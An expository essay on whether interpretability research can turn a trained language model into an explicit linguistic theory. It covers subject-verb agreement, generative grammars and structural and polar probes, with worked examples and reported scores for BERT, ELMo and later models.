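# Whether interpretability can turn a trained language model into an explicit linguistic theory

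## Language models, grammars and what a linguistic theory must do

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word (or, in some designs, a missing one). In learning to write fluent English, such models have picked up a good deal of its grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model assigns a higher probability to a plural verb than to a singular one, though nobody programmed it to. A linguist would account for this by writing down a rule. The network contains only millions or billions of numbers adjusted in training, with no rule in readable form. Interpretability researchers study those numbers and the calculations that use them, looking for structure that a person can understand. Whether their work could produce a linguistic theory depends on what they find and on what a linguistic theory must do.

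Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that language models can inform linguistic theories but do not replace them. They also describe a more pessimistic view, which they find among people who build neural networks, that complex behaviour may be too complex for any theory humans could grasp. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, who said of networks that detect pedestrians in images that if simple rules for the task existed, someone would have solved it long ago. Language is a better test of this view than pedestrian detection because linguists already have rules to compare with what is found inside the network.

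### Inside a language model

A neural network computes one list of numbers from another. Its basic unit multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to the sum, which gives σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) (Linzen and Baroni 2021, *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*). The weights start out random. At each step of training, a program compares the network's prediction with the word that actually came next and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. For example, training raises the probability of "play" after "The children went outside to". The training text has no labels for subjects, verbs or clauses.

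Nearly all modern language models are transformers (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). A transformer first turns each token, which is a word or a piece of a word, into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues 2021) describes this process in terms that later work has widely adopted. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back in. At any depth, the running vector is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vectors that the network computes along the way are called its activations.

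A layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from one word position to another. For position i, a head computes a set of attention weights Aᵢⱼ, one for each position j up to and including i, which add up to 1. It then adds to position i the vector Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ, where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and W is a matrix fixed in training. The weights A determine where the information comes from, and W determines what the head copies and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate, so a researcher can know where a head gets its information without knowing what it copies. The second part consists of neurons, which are single units of the σ kind and process each word position separately. There are typically four times as many neurons as there are numbers in the residual stream.

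To predict the word after "The keys to the cabinet", the model uses the vector at "cabinet", which initially contains no information about "keys". Neurons work on one position at a time, so attention heads have to bring that information, either directly or through the words in between. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A property such as "the subject is plural" may therefore lie along a direction that spans hundreds of coordinates, none of which means anything alone.

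### Trees, agreement and islands

In "The keys to the cabinet rust", the verb agrees with "keys" even though "cabinet" is closer to it. The sentence is adapted from an example in Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* tested whether an older type of network could learn which noun controls a verb.

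One way to draw the structure of the sentence is a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, its head. The main predicate depends on nothing and forms the root:

```
rust
└── keys
    ├── The
    └── cabinet
        ├── to
        └── the
```

In the sentence, "cabinet" is next to the verb and "keys" is four places away, but in the tree "keys" is one step from the verb and "cabinet" is two. The tree follows the annotation scheme described in *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021), which was then in use for 104 languages. The scheme makes content words the heads and function words their dependents, so "to" sits below "cabinet". Other linguists would make "to" the head of "to the cabinet", which would put "cabinet" three steps from "rust". Any tree therefore already reflects some theoretical assumptions, and a network that fails to match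 one kind of tree may match another.

The tree helps explain agreement, the matching of a verb's form to the number of its subject ("the key rusts", "the keys rust"). In "The keys to the cabinet rust", "cabinet" is an attractor, a noun between subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's. A learner that made each verb agree with the nearest noun would be right most of the time but would produce *"The keys to the cabinet rusts" (the asterisk marks an ungrammatical sentence). Looking back a fixed number of words does not work either, because a subject can have modifiers of any length.

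Attractors cause agreement errors in people too. Bock and Miller (1991), in *Broken Agreement*, cite spoken errors such as "The time for fun and games are over". When they had speakers complete sentence fragments, the number of the noun just before the verb had a large effect on the errors. Whether that noun named something living had no effect, and neither did the length of the intervening phrase. Haskell, Thornton and MacDonald (2010) describe as robust the finding that speakers make more agreement errors after "the key to the cabinets" than after "the keys to the cabinet". The sentence about rust has the second pattern, which produces fewer errors.

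Agreement links two words that are both present, whereas a filler–gap dependency links a displaced phrase to an empty position. In "I know who you insulted yesterday", the object of "insulted" is "who", which stands at the front of its clause and leaves a gap after the verb. Replacing "who" with "that" gives the ungrammatical *"I know that you insulted yesterday". These two sentences are a minimal pair because they differ only in the feature under study. Researchers use minimal pairs to get something like a grammatical judgement from a system that only produces probabilities. In work that Linzen and Baroni review, Ethan Wilcox and colleagues compared the probability of "yesterday" across such versions. If the probability is lower where the grammar forbids the gap, the network is sensitive to the dependency.

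Gaps are allowed only in some positions. "I know who the family bought the painting by last year" is acceptable, with its gap after "by". *"I know who the painting by fetched a high price at auction" is not, because the gap is inside the subject of the clause. Linguists call a structure from which a phrase cannot normally be displaced an island, a term that goes back to John Ross's work of 1967. Islands pose a problem for anything that learns from text alone, because the main evidence for them is the absence of certain sentences.

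### What makes a grammar explicit

School grammars tell the reader that a verb agrees with its subject and leave the reader to find the subject. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky asked for more. A generative grammar, in his sense, is a system of rules that assigns structures to sentences in an explicit and well-defined way, without relying on the intelligence of whoever reads it. A very small one might look like this:

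```
S      →  NP[n] V[n]
NP[n]  →  the N[n]
NP[n]  →  the N[n] PP
PP     →  to NP[m]
N[sg]  →  key, cabinet       N[pl]  →  keys, cabinets
V[sg]  →  rusts              V[pl]  →  rust
```

The arrow means "may consist of". S is a sentence, NP a noun phrase and PP a prepositional phrase; n and m each stand for singular or plural, and a letter keeps one value throughout a rule. To derive the running sentence, begin with S and choose plural for n. That gives a plural noun phrase followed by "rust". Expand the noun phrase as "the keys" plus a PP, and the PP as "to" plus a singular noun phrase, "the cabinet". No sequence of choices leads to "the keys to the cabinet rusts", because the rule that introduces the verb mentions only the number of the whole subject, and the number of "cabinet" never reaches it. Since a noun phrase can contain a PP that contains another noun phrase, these few lines generate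 infinitely many sentences from eight words. (English agreement as a whole takes more than this, as "a lot of the boys" suggests.)

A generative grammar does not describe how people produce sentences in real time. Chomsky separates competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge under limits of memory and attention, and he insists that a generative grammar "is not a model for a speaker or a hearer". The speaker who said that the time for fun and games "are over" made an error, but the error does not refute the rule that verbs agree with their subjects. This distinction is harder to apply to neural networks. If a model picks the wrong verb form after an attractor such as "games", it might follow the right rule and have slipped, or it might follow a different rule that usually gives the same answer. Error rates alone may not distinguish these cases,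 which is one good reason to examine the model's internals.

Linguists grade theories by three levels of adequacy. *Levels of adequacy* gives the usual summary, in which a grammar is observationally adequate if it correctly separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical combinations of expressions. It is descriptively adequate if it also captures the tacit knowledge behind a native speaker's intuitions. A general theory of possible grammars is explanatorily adequate to the extent that it selects the descriptively adequate grammar based on the kind of data a child receives. *Aspects* defines only the descriptive and explanatory levels; the observational level comes from Chomsky's earlier writing. He gave little weight to covering the data alone, because conflicting theories can often cover the same data.

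Chesi (2025), in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, applies the levels to language models. On his account, a model that produces grammatical sentences it has not encountered before is observationally adequate, but its critics mostly agree that its workings are too unintelligible to be a theory in the strict sense. Chesi prefers to measure intelligibility rather than argue about it, and proposes judging descriptive adequacy by the size of a theory. He considers two grammars devised by Chomsky, {X → YWB, X → YW} and {X → BWY, X → YW}, which have the same number of rules and symbols. Only the first grammar's rules begin with the same symbols, so only that grammar can be compressed, to X → YW(B), where B is optional. Chomsky offered the pair to show that size does not matter; Chesi replies that the grammar Chomsky prefers is the smaller one after compression.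 This reply works for the pair, but it does not fully answer a point in *Aspects*, that what counts as simple is itself an empirical hypothesis within a theory of language and not something known beforehand. Still, some demand for compression seems unavoidable, because a description of a network that is as long as the network explains very little.

### What the theory would be about

Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's vector at "cabinet" that encodes the grammatical number of "keys", and show that the model's choice of verb depends on it. They could be making a claim about that network, about English, or about people who speak English. A claim about the network applies only to that network, since another trained on the same text might work differently. English verbs would agree with their subjects even if no one had ever built a network, so the finding is at most evidence for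 a claim about English. A claim about speakers has to be tested with experiments on speakers, for instance on when they make attraction errors.

Generative linguists may resist separating the language from the speaker, since for Chomsky a grammar of English is a description of what an idealised speaker knows. The separation is still useful here, because a rule can sort English sentences correctly without matching anything in a speaker's head. The inference from network to speaker draws the most criticism. Futrell and Mahowald report that several commentators object that a model can match human behaviour without sharing the procedure behind it. They accept that behaviour alone does not justify the inference, and propose using networks as model systems that supply hypotheses about the brain, as in research on vision.

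Chesi adds that people often compare the wrong things. In his view, a trained model resembles an adult's competence, while the untrained architecture corresponds to a child's capacity to learn language. If he is right, even a perfect account of one trained model would not achieve explanatory adequacy without also explaining how training produces that model. The same applies to Marco Baroni's proposal that a trained network already is a grammar.

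### Five tests for a recovered mechanism

The following are working tests for judging what interpretability has recovered. They draw on the ideas above, but linguists have not agreed on them as a standard.

1. Explicit statement. Someone can write the mechanism down as a finite set of rules or steps, and another person can apply it without running the network or guessing what the author meant.

2. Coverage. The statement gives the right result across the construction it is meant to describe, rare cases included. Averages mislead here. Linzen and colleagues trained a network to guess a verb's number from nothing but the common nouns before it, and it erred in only 4.2% of cases from Wikipedia, because the subject is usually the nearest noun. Where the last noun before the verb was an attractor, it erred in 46.4%.

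3. Generalisation to new sentences. The statement keeps working on words and structures that played no part in finding it. Nonsense is useful for this: in a study that Linzen and Baroni describe, Kristina Gulordava and colleagues tested agreement in strings like "the colorless green ideas near the duck are", where meaning gives no help.

4. Correct predictions under intervention. An intervention changes an activation inside the network to see what happens to the output. If a certain direction really encodes a plural subject, switching it to singular should make the model favour "rusts", and switching the number of "cabinet" should leave the verb alone.

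5. New predictions about language or speakers. The mechanism leads to a claim about sentences or people that linguists did not already have and can go and check.

Passing one test guarantees little about the others. A list of a million grammatical sentences covers a lot of English but doesn't generalise to new sentences. The eight-word grammar is explicit and extends to sentences nobody has written, but it is only a guess about how a network works until someone intervenes on the network to check. A mechanism could pass every test but the last by reproducing a rule that linguists wrote down decades ago. Finding it would be a discovery about the network, but linguists might learn nothing new about English from it.

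## Reading sentence trees from a model's activations with structural probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict a linguistic property from a larger model's activations. The simplest probes label single words, for instance as nouns or verbs. A tree is harder to predict because it relates every word in a sentence to every other, while the activations consist of one vector, or list of numbers, per word. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, proposed looking for the tree in the distances between these vectors. If "keys" and "rust" are neighbours in the tree, some part of their vectors should be close together.

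### From activations to distances

Let hᵢ be the activation for word i at some layer. It is a list of m numbers, where m is about a thousand in the models that Hewitt and Manning studied. The structural probe is a matrix B with k rows and m columns. Multiplying hᵢ by B gives a new vector of k numbers. The probe's estimate of the tree distance between words i and j is

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The probe computes the squared distance between two words by subtracting one activation from the other, multiplying the difference by the matrix B, and summing the squares of the resulting numbers. It uses B because an activation carries a word's meaning, position and much else besides syntax. B can discard directions unrelated to syntax and stretch or shrink the rest. These directions can span many coordinates.

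To find B, the researchers need sentences that already have trees. The tree distance d(i, j) is the number of links on the path between two words. Training adjusts B to minimise

Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

where s runs over the training sentences and |s| is the number of words in s. Dividing by |s|² stops long sentences from dominating, since they contain many more pairs. The language model itself stays fixed, and the same B has to serve every sentence.

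Hewitt and Manning deliberately kept the probe this simple. They grant that a deep neural network reading the same activations would almost certainly produce better trees. But if that network had learned to parse by itself, as it might, its success would reveal little about the activations. Their strict hypothesis is that a single linear map gives every pair of words in a sentence the right distance.

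The distance between the linked words "keys" and "rust" is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which word depends on the other. Hewitt and Manning therefore train a second matrix B, the depth probe, so that ‖Bhᵢ‖² matches the number of links between word i and the root. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

### The running sentence, worked through

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, give a recipe for placing any tree in space so that squared distances equal tree distances. Put the root at the origin. Then put each dependent one unit away from its head, in a direction perpendicular to every direction used so far. "The keys to the cabinet rust" has six words and five links, so it needs five directions. The following invented vectors stand for Bh, the activations after multiplication by B:

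```
rust      (0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
keys      (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
The       (1, 1, 0, 0, 0)
cabinet   (1, 0, 1, 0, 0)
to        (1, 0, 1, 1, 0)
the       (1, 0, 1, 0, 1)
```

"Keys" minus "rust" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which has a squared length of 1. "Cabinet" minus "rust" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), with a squared length of 2. The noun right beside the verb is thus twice as far from it, on this measure, as the noun four words away. The full set of squared distances is:

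| | The | keys | to | the | cabinet | rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| keys | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| to | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| the | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| cabinet | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| rust | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

To turn the table into a tree, the researchers compute a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total length. One way to find it is to start from any word and keep adding the shortest link to a word not yet included. From "rust", the shortest link leads to "keys". "The" and "cabinet" are each 1 away from "keys", so they come next, and then "to" and "the" attach to "cabinet". All five links have length 1 and every other pair is at least 2 apart, so no other tree is as short. The squared lengths of the vectors are 0 for "rust", 1 for "keys", 2 for "The" and "cabinet", and 3 for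 "to" and "the". These match the words' depths in the tree, so here a single set of vectors also gives the direction of each link.

Distances computed from real activations match the tree less closely. Suppose B put "cabinet" at 0.9 from "rust" and 1.2 from "keys". The spanning tree would then attach "cabinet" to the verb, and four of its five links (80%) would be right. Researchers call the proportion of correct links across a whole test corpus the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS).

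Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones, but left open why. Plain distances can't fit the tree of the running sentence. "Rust" and "cabinet" would have to be 2 apart, with "keys" 1 from each, which puts "keys" halfway between them. By the same reasoning, "keys" is halfway between "rust" and "The", so "The" and "cabinet" would occupy the same point, although they are two links apart in the tree. Coenen and colleagues prove that squared distances can fit any tree, and that every power below 2 fails for some tree.

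Coenen and colleagues also point out that the directions can be random, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. A network could in principle build such an arrangement locally, by adding a random step to the head's vector for each dependent. BERT, one of the models that Hewitt and Manning probed, only approximates the ideal. Coenen and colleagues found that the average squared length of a single link, which should be 1, ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation.

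### Scores on ELMo, BERT and later models

The original results are for ELMo and BERT, two older models that were prominent in 2019. ELMo is a recurrent network, an older design that passes information along the sentence word by word. BERT is a transformer that learned by filling in missing words, so its vector for a word can draw on the words on either side of it. The test sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English. Their trees follow Stanford Dependencies, an older scheme that makes "to" the head of "cabinet".

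| Vectors | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Roots found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| ELMo word vectors with an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo word vectors averaged with their neighbours | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
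| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |

The distance correlation measures how well the probe ranks word pairs from near to far. The lower four rows are baselines. Linking each word to the next gets almost half the links right, so a score of 50% is not evidence that a model represents syntax. The untrained recurrent layer has the same capacity as ELMo's trained layer, but the probe scores 17 points higher on the trained one. Hewitt and Manning also varied k, the number of rows in B, and found no gain in accuracy beyond 64 or 128, so the information the probe uses takes up a small part of the available space.

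Closeness in the tree may explain agreement, with the verb taking its number from the nearest noun in the tree regardless of which words are next to it in the sentence. In the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt shows BERT's distances for four sentences with more and more attractors. The subject and verb stay close in all of them, though the trees contain mistakes, such as attaching "the" to a verb. Hewitt cautions that BERT sees the verb form in these sentences and does not have to predict it. Four sentences are also too few to test the explanation.

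Scores are lower for recent models. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The best layer of each model gave a UUAS between 56% and 67% and a distance correlation between 0.65 and 0.76. These scores don't show that newer models know less syntax, because the probes had to reproduce Universal Dependencies trees for sentences from the web. On the *Wall Street Journal* sentences, GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, reaches 77.6% in Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*. All 13 models are also handicapped by reading from left to right. When such a model computes its vector for "keys", it has not yet read "rust", so it can set the distance between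 the two words only through its vector for "rust".

An overall score also hides large differences between grammatical relations. Vigneaux and colleagues scored 42 relations separately in five models. Probes recover fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries best. They do worst on links between whole clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". For BERT-base, three quantities explain 74% of the variation between relations: the average distance in words (on a logarithmic scale), the spread of those distances, and the diversity of the head words. Relations are harder to recover when their links are longer or their heads have very different meanings. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) had already reported the effect of length.

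The effect of diversity bears on whether the model has learned anything like a rule. The rule that a verb agrees with its subject applies to every verb alike, so a representation that depends on the particular verb is less general than the rule. Vigneaux and colleagues write of "limitations of abstraction". Another possible explanation is that a single linear map has trouble aligning very different heads even when the network treats them all the same way.

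### A curved version of the probe

Nothing guarantees that a network stores syntax in a form that a linear map can read. A bigger, non-linear probe could check, but its extra parameters might account for any improvement. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, avoided the problem with kernels. A kernel κ(x, y) measures the similarity of two vectors, and every kernel of a suitable kind defines a squared distance, κ(x, x) − 2κ(x, y) + κ(y, y). If κ is the dot product of Bx and By, this is just Hewitt and Manning's formula. White and colleagues tried other kernels, among them the radial basis function, which gives the squared distance

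2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

The number σ sets the scale. The matrix B has exactly as many entries as before.

They compared the probes on multilingual BERT in six languages, using Universal Dependencies trees. The radial basis function kernel raised the UUAS in all six, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil, the largest gain. A polynomial kernel helped only in English and Tamil, and a sigmoid kernel did worse in all six languages. The improvement therefore depends on the choice of kernel, not on nonlinearity alone.

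The distance correlation, however, fell in English, Finnish and Korean. White and colleagues suggest this is because the formula's value can never exceed 2. "To" and "rust" are three links apart, which is already over that limit. The curved probe separates neighbours from non-neighbours better but ranks distant pairs worse, and the UUAS measures only the first of these.

White and colleagues speculate that this curve arises because BERT stores syntax in a form its attention heads can use. In BERT, one word's attention to another is proportional to exp((Khᵢ)·(Qhⱼ)/√d), where K and Q are matrices learned in training and d is the number of entries in the resulting vectors. If the transformed vectors all have length 1, the radial basis kernel has the same exponential form. The resemblance is loose, since attention multiplies the two words' vectors by different matrices and need not be symmetric,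 as a distance must be.

### Subjects, objects and angles

In "The keys scratch the cabinet", both nouns depend directly on the verb, so distance and depth in the tree don't distinguish the subject from the object, even though the verb agrees only with the subject. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that the direction from one word's vector to the other's encodes the missing information.

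For two linked words, take the difference s = hᵢ − hⱼ. The polar probe is again a single matrix B. Its training objective adds a second part to the distance error. For any two links s and s′, that part is

(cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

where t is 1 if the links are of the same type and 0 otherwise. Two subject links should therefore point the same way (cosine 1), and a subject link and an object link should be perpendicular (cosine 0). The researchers gave this part ten times the weight of the distance error. To classify a new link, they compare it with the average link of each type and choose the type whose cosine is largest, ignoring the sign. The sign then shows which of the two words is the head.

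A polar probe cannot meet both parts of its objective exactly. The running sentence has two determiner links, from "The" to "keys" and from "the" to "cabinet". If these are parallel and equally long, the four words form a parallelogram, and "The" is as close to "the" as "keys" is to "cabinet". The squared distance between "The" and "the" is then 1, although they are three links apart. A trained polar probe has to compromise, but this seems to do little harm, because in Llama-2-7B it recovers about as many links as the structural probe does.

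Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the polar probe on 11,827 English sentences from the web and applied it to Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large. They measured how often two links of the same type are better aligned than two links of different types, where chance is 50%. The polar probe reached 95%, compared with 74% for the structural probe and 80% for the raw activations. On a network with random weights, it stayed at 50%. The raw activations probably score high because nouns cluster with nouns and verbs with verbs, and the parts of speech of two linked words already indicate much about the relation between them.

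The labelled attachment score is a stricter measure, which counts a link only if its position, direction and type are all correct. At layer 16, the best layer in each model, the score was 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama-2-7B and 60.6% for Mistral-7B. The Llama-2-7B score was nearly twice the structural probe's. The probe worked best with an output of 128 numbers.

They also built 100 sentences with nested clauses, such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". After projection to two dimensions, the words of the main clause had almost the same positions with and without the nested clauses. One would expect this consistency from a grammar, but the probe still got some links in the nested sentences wrong.

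An earlier probe, DepProbe, also produces directed and labelled trees. *Sort by Structure* (2022) describes it as having one matrix for the structure and another for the labels, and as reading each label from the dependent word alone. Diego-Simón and colleagues report that their polar probe performs about as well. The difference matters for interpretation because the polar probe represents being a subject as a relation between two words, as a grammar does, while DepProbe represents it as a property of the dependent word.

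### Following a tree through the layers

A structural probe trained on one layer shows the tree only at that layer. In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) studied the order in which parts of the tree appear across layers. They distinguish the macro-structure, which is the root verb and its direct dependents, from the micro-structure inside each phrase. In the running sentence, the link between "keys" and "rust" is macro-structure, and the four links within "The keys to the cabinet" are micro-structure.

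For each layer ℓ they train a structural probe on a weighted average of all layers up to ℓ, and compute S(ℓ), the UUAS for one part of the tree. The expected layer is the average layer number, with each layer weighted by how much it improved the score:

E = Σ ℓ · (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)) / Σ (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1))

Suppose the score for some part starts at 20%, rises to 60% at layer 2 and to 80% at layer 4, and does not change at any other layer. The expected layer is then (2 × 40 + 4 × 20) / 60, or about 2.7.

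The study used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees produced by an automatic parser. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the macro-structure had the highest expected layer for all four sentence types. BERT seems to assemble phrases first and then connect them to the verb. This is compatible with Vigneaux and colleagues' finding that deeper layers are better at links between distant words. In GPT-2, however, the two kinds of structure emerged at about the same depth, so bottom-up building may be typical of models that can use the whole sentence to represent each word.

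Someya and colleagues then tested subject-verb agreement with 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base preferred the grammatical version in 984 pairs and BERT-large in 983. In the sentences that BERT-base got wrong, the macro-structure tended to form too early; in those that BERT-large got wrong, it tended to form too late. The researchers infer that there is a best time for connecting subject and verb, but 16 and 17 errors that point in opposite directions are weak evidence for this. Moreover, in the failures they illustrate, such as "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", both nouns are plural. Attraction to the nearest noun can't explain these errors, because it would have produced the correct verb.

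### What a probe returns

A trained probe maps activations to trees. Parsing a new sentence with it requires running the language model, multiplying the activations by the probe's matrix B, and computing the spanning tree. B does not explain how the model computed those activations, and its 64 rows and 1,024 columns add another 65,536 unexplained numbers. Vigneaux and colleagues note that nobody has yet proved that a model relies on the encoding that structural probes detect.

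Unlike the eight-word grammar, a structural probe doesn't generate sentences or exclude ungrammatical ones. Any set of points has a minimum spanning tree, so a probe will return one for *"The keys to the cabinet rusts", which the grammar excludes, and for the same words in random order. When Hewitt gave BERT a plural verb with a singular subject, the distances looked much the same as before.

Finally, the probe's trees are the ones that linguists supplied for training. Diego-Simón and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, and say that discovering unsuspected structure would take a probe that learns without labelled examples. The activations seem to contain more than the trees. Chen and Chin compared questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?". The embedded subject and its verb are one link apart in all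 three trees. Yet in all 13 models, at most layers, the probe put them closest together in the third question and furthest apart in the second. The extra word "to" might explain the larger distance in the second question, but not the difference between the first and third, in both of which the subject and verb are adjacent.

Chen and Chin offer one possible explanation from Chomsky's theory of phases, in which a derivation completes a sentence in chunks and words within a completed chunk belong more closely together. Agreement is an obvious alternative explanation, because only "he ate" has a verb with tense. To rule it out, they replaced the main verb's activation without changing the words, and the distances changed as the phase account predicts in 8 of the 13 models. Even in those models, the probe only measures a distance that shrinks in one kind of clause and grows in another, and the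 rule that might explain this came from a linguist.

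## Whether probes find syntax that the model has and uses

A structural probe can score well on BERT's activations even if BERT neither has a sentence's syntax tree nor uses it. The probe may have learned some of the syntax from its own training sentences, and its score depends on which linguists drew the trees. The information the probe reads may also have no effect on the words BERT predicts.

### What the probe learns for itself

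A probe that labels "keys" as a plural noun may have found a direction that encodes plural nouns, or it may have recognised the word "keys" and memorised its usual label. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how accurate a probe can be by memorising.

A control task replaces the correct answers with arbitrary ones that depend only on the word. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared, so "cabinet" might always count as a preposition. For dependency links, they randomly gave each word one of three rules, which linked it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. If the rule for "keys" is the last word and the rule for "cabinet" is the first, then in "The keys to the cabinet rust", "keys" links to "rust" and "cabinet"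 links to "The". A language model can't have learned these pairings from text, so a probe that gets them right has presumably memorised them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Task and probe (first layer of ELMo) | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
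| Dependency links, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The bilinear probe scores a pair of words by multiplying their activations through a single matrix, while the probes with a hidden layer are small neural networks. On parts of speech, the hidden layer adds 0.1 points of real accuracy and more than 20 points of memorising. On dependency links, the probes with a hidden layer fit the arbitrary rules slightly better than they fit English. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity for parts of speech to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. For dependency links, the most accurate probes had a hidden layer even after Hewitt and Liang tuned all the probes for selectivity. They infer that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of the information about trees.

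Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe tags words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier for the probe to identify the word and look up its usual tag.

Control tasks have also drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best strategy for a control task is pure memorisation, which makes it unlike any real linguistic task. A word's tag never changes in a control task, whereas "love" is a noun in some English sentences and a verb in others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. If that were so, the probe should succeed whatever activations it reads.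 *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring instead how much information is needed to transmit the labels and the probe together. This measure penalises a probe for memorising, much as Chesi's proposal penalises a grammar for its length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on probe accuracy.

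A probe could pass this check and still use a shortcut. Keys are usually metal and cabinets are often wooden, so a probe could link "keys" to "rust" by meaning alone. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested probes on sentences without such clues. They took parsed English sentences from the web and replaced many of the words with pseudowords, which look like English but mean nothing, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". Each pseudoword had the same part of speech and ending as the word it replaced, so the tree stayed the same. The running sentence might become "The blens to the prock drust". With these words added, the eight-word grammar parses the sentence as before.

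Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using activations from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. One was the structural probe. The other, which they call the perceptron probe, computes distances in the same way, but its training rewards the correct spanning tree instead of correct distances. Both did worse on the pseudoword sentences with all three models:

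- The perceptron probe lost an average of 15.4 points of UUAS, the percentage of correct links. With BERT it remained 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that had only fixed word vectors and word positions.
- For the structural probe, the baseline was a fixed tree made of the commonest links for each sentence length. BERT's lead over it in distance correlation fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017.
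- GPT-2's distance correlation fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 that comes from linking each word to the next.

The probes evidently relied partly on meaning. It is less clear what the drop shows about the models, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about them. Training a probe on ordinary sentences does nothing to stop it from using meaning. Training it on pseudoword sentences would be fairer, but they did not have enough pseudowords. The language models had also had no chance to learn how these words behave. BERT's remaining lead of 20 points is large enough that I would not attribute all of it to meaning.

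*Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021) reviews a more troubling result. Sinha and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa on text with scrambled word order, and a dependency probe could still recover trees from these models with considerable accuracy. It could even do this for a model trained on words drawn independently of one another. Such a model can have learned very little about how words combine, so the probe must have supplied most of the syntactic knowledge.

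*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* reports that probes become less accurate as the linked words get farther apart. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", putting three words between the subject and verb cut accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also falls as links get deeper in the tree. For links whose head is ten levels down, the trained probes do about as well as distances between the raw activations. Surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word, had little effect on accuracy.

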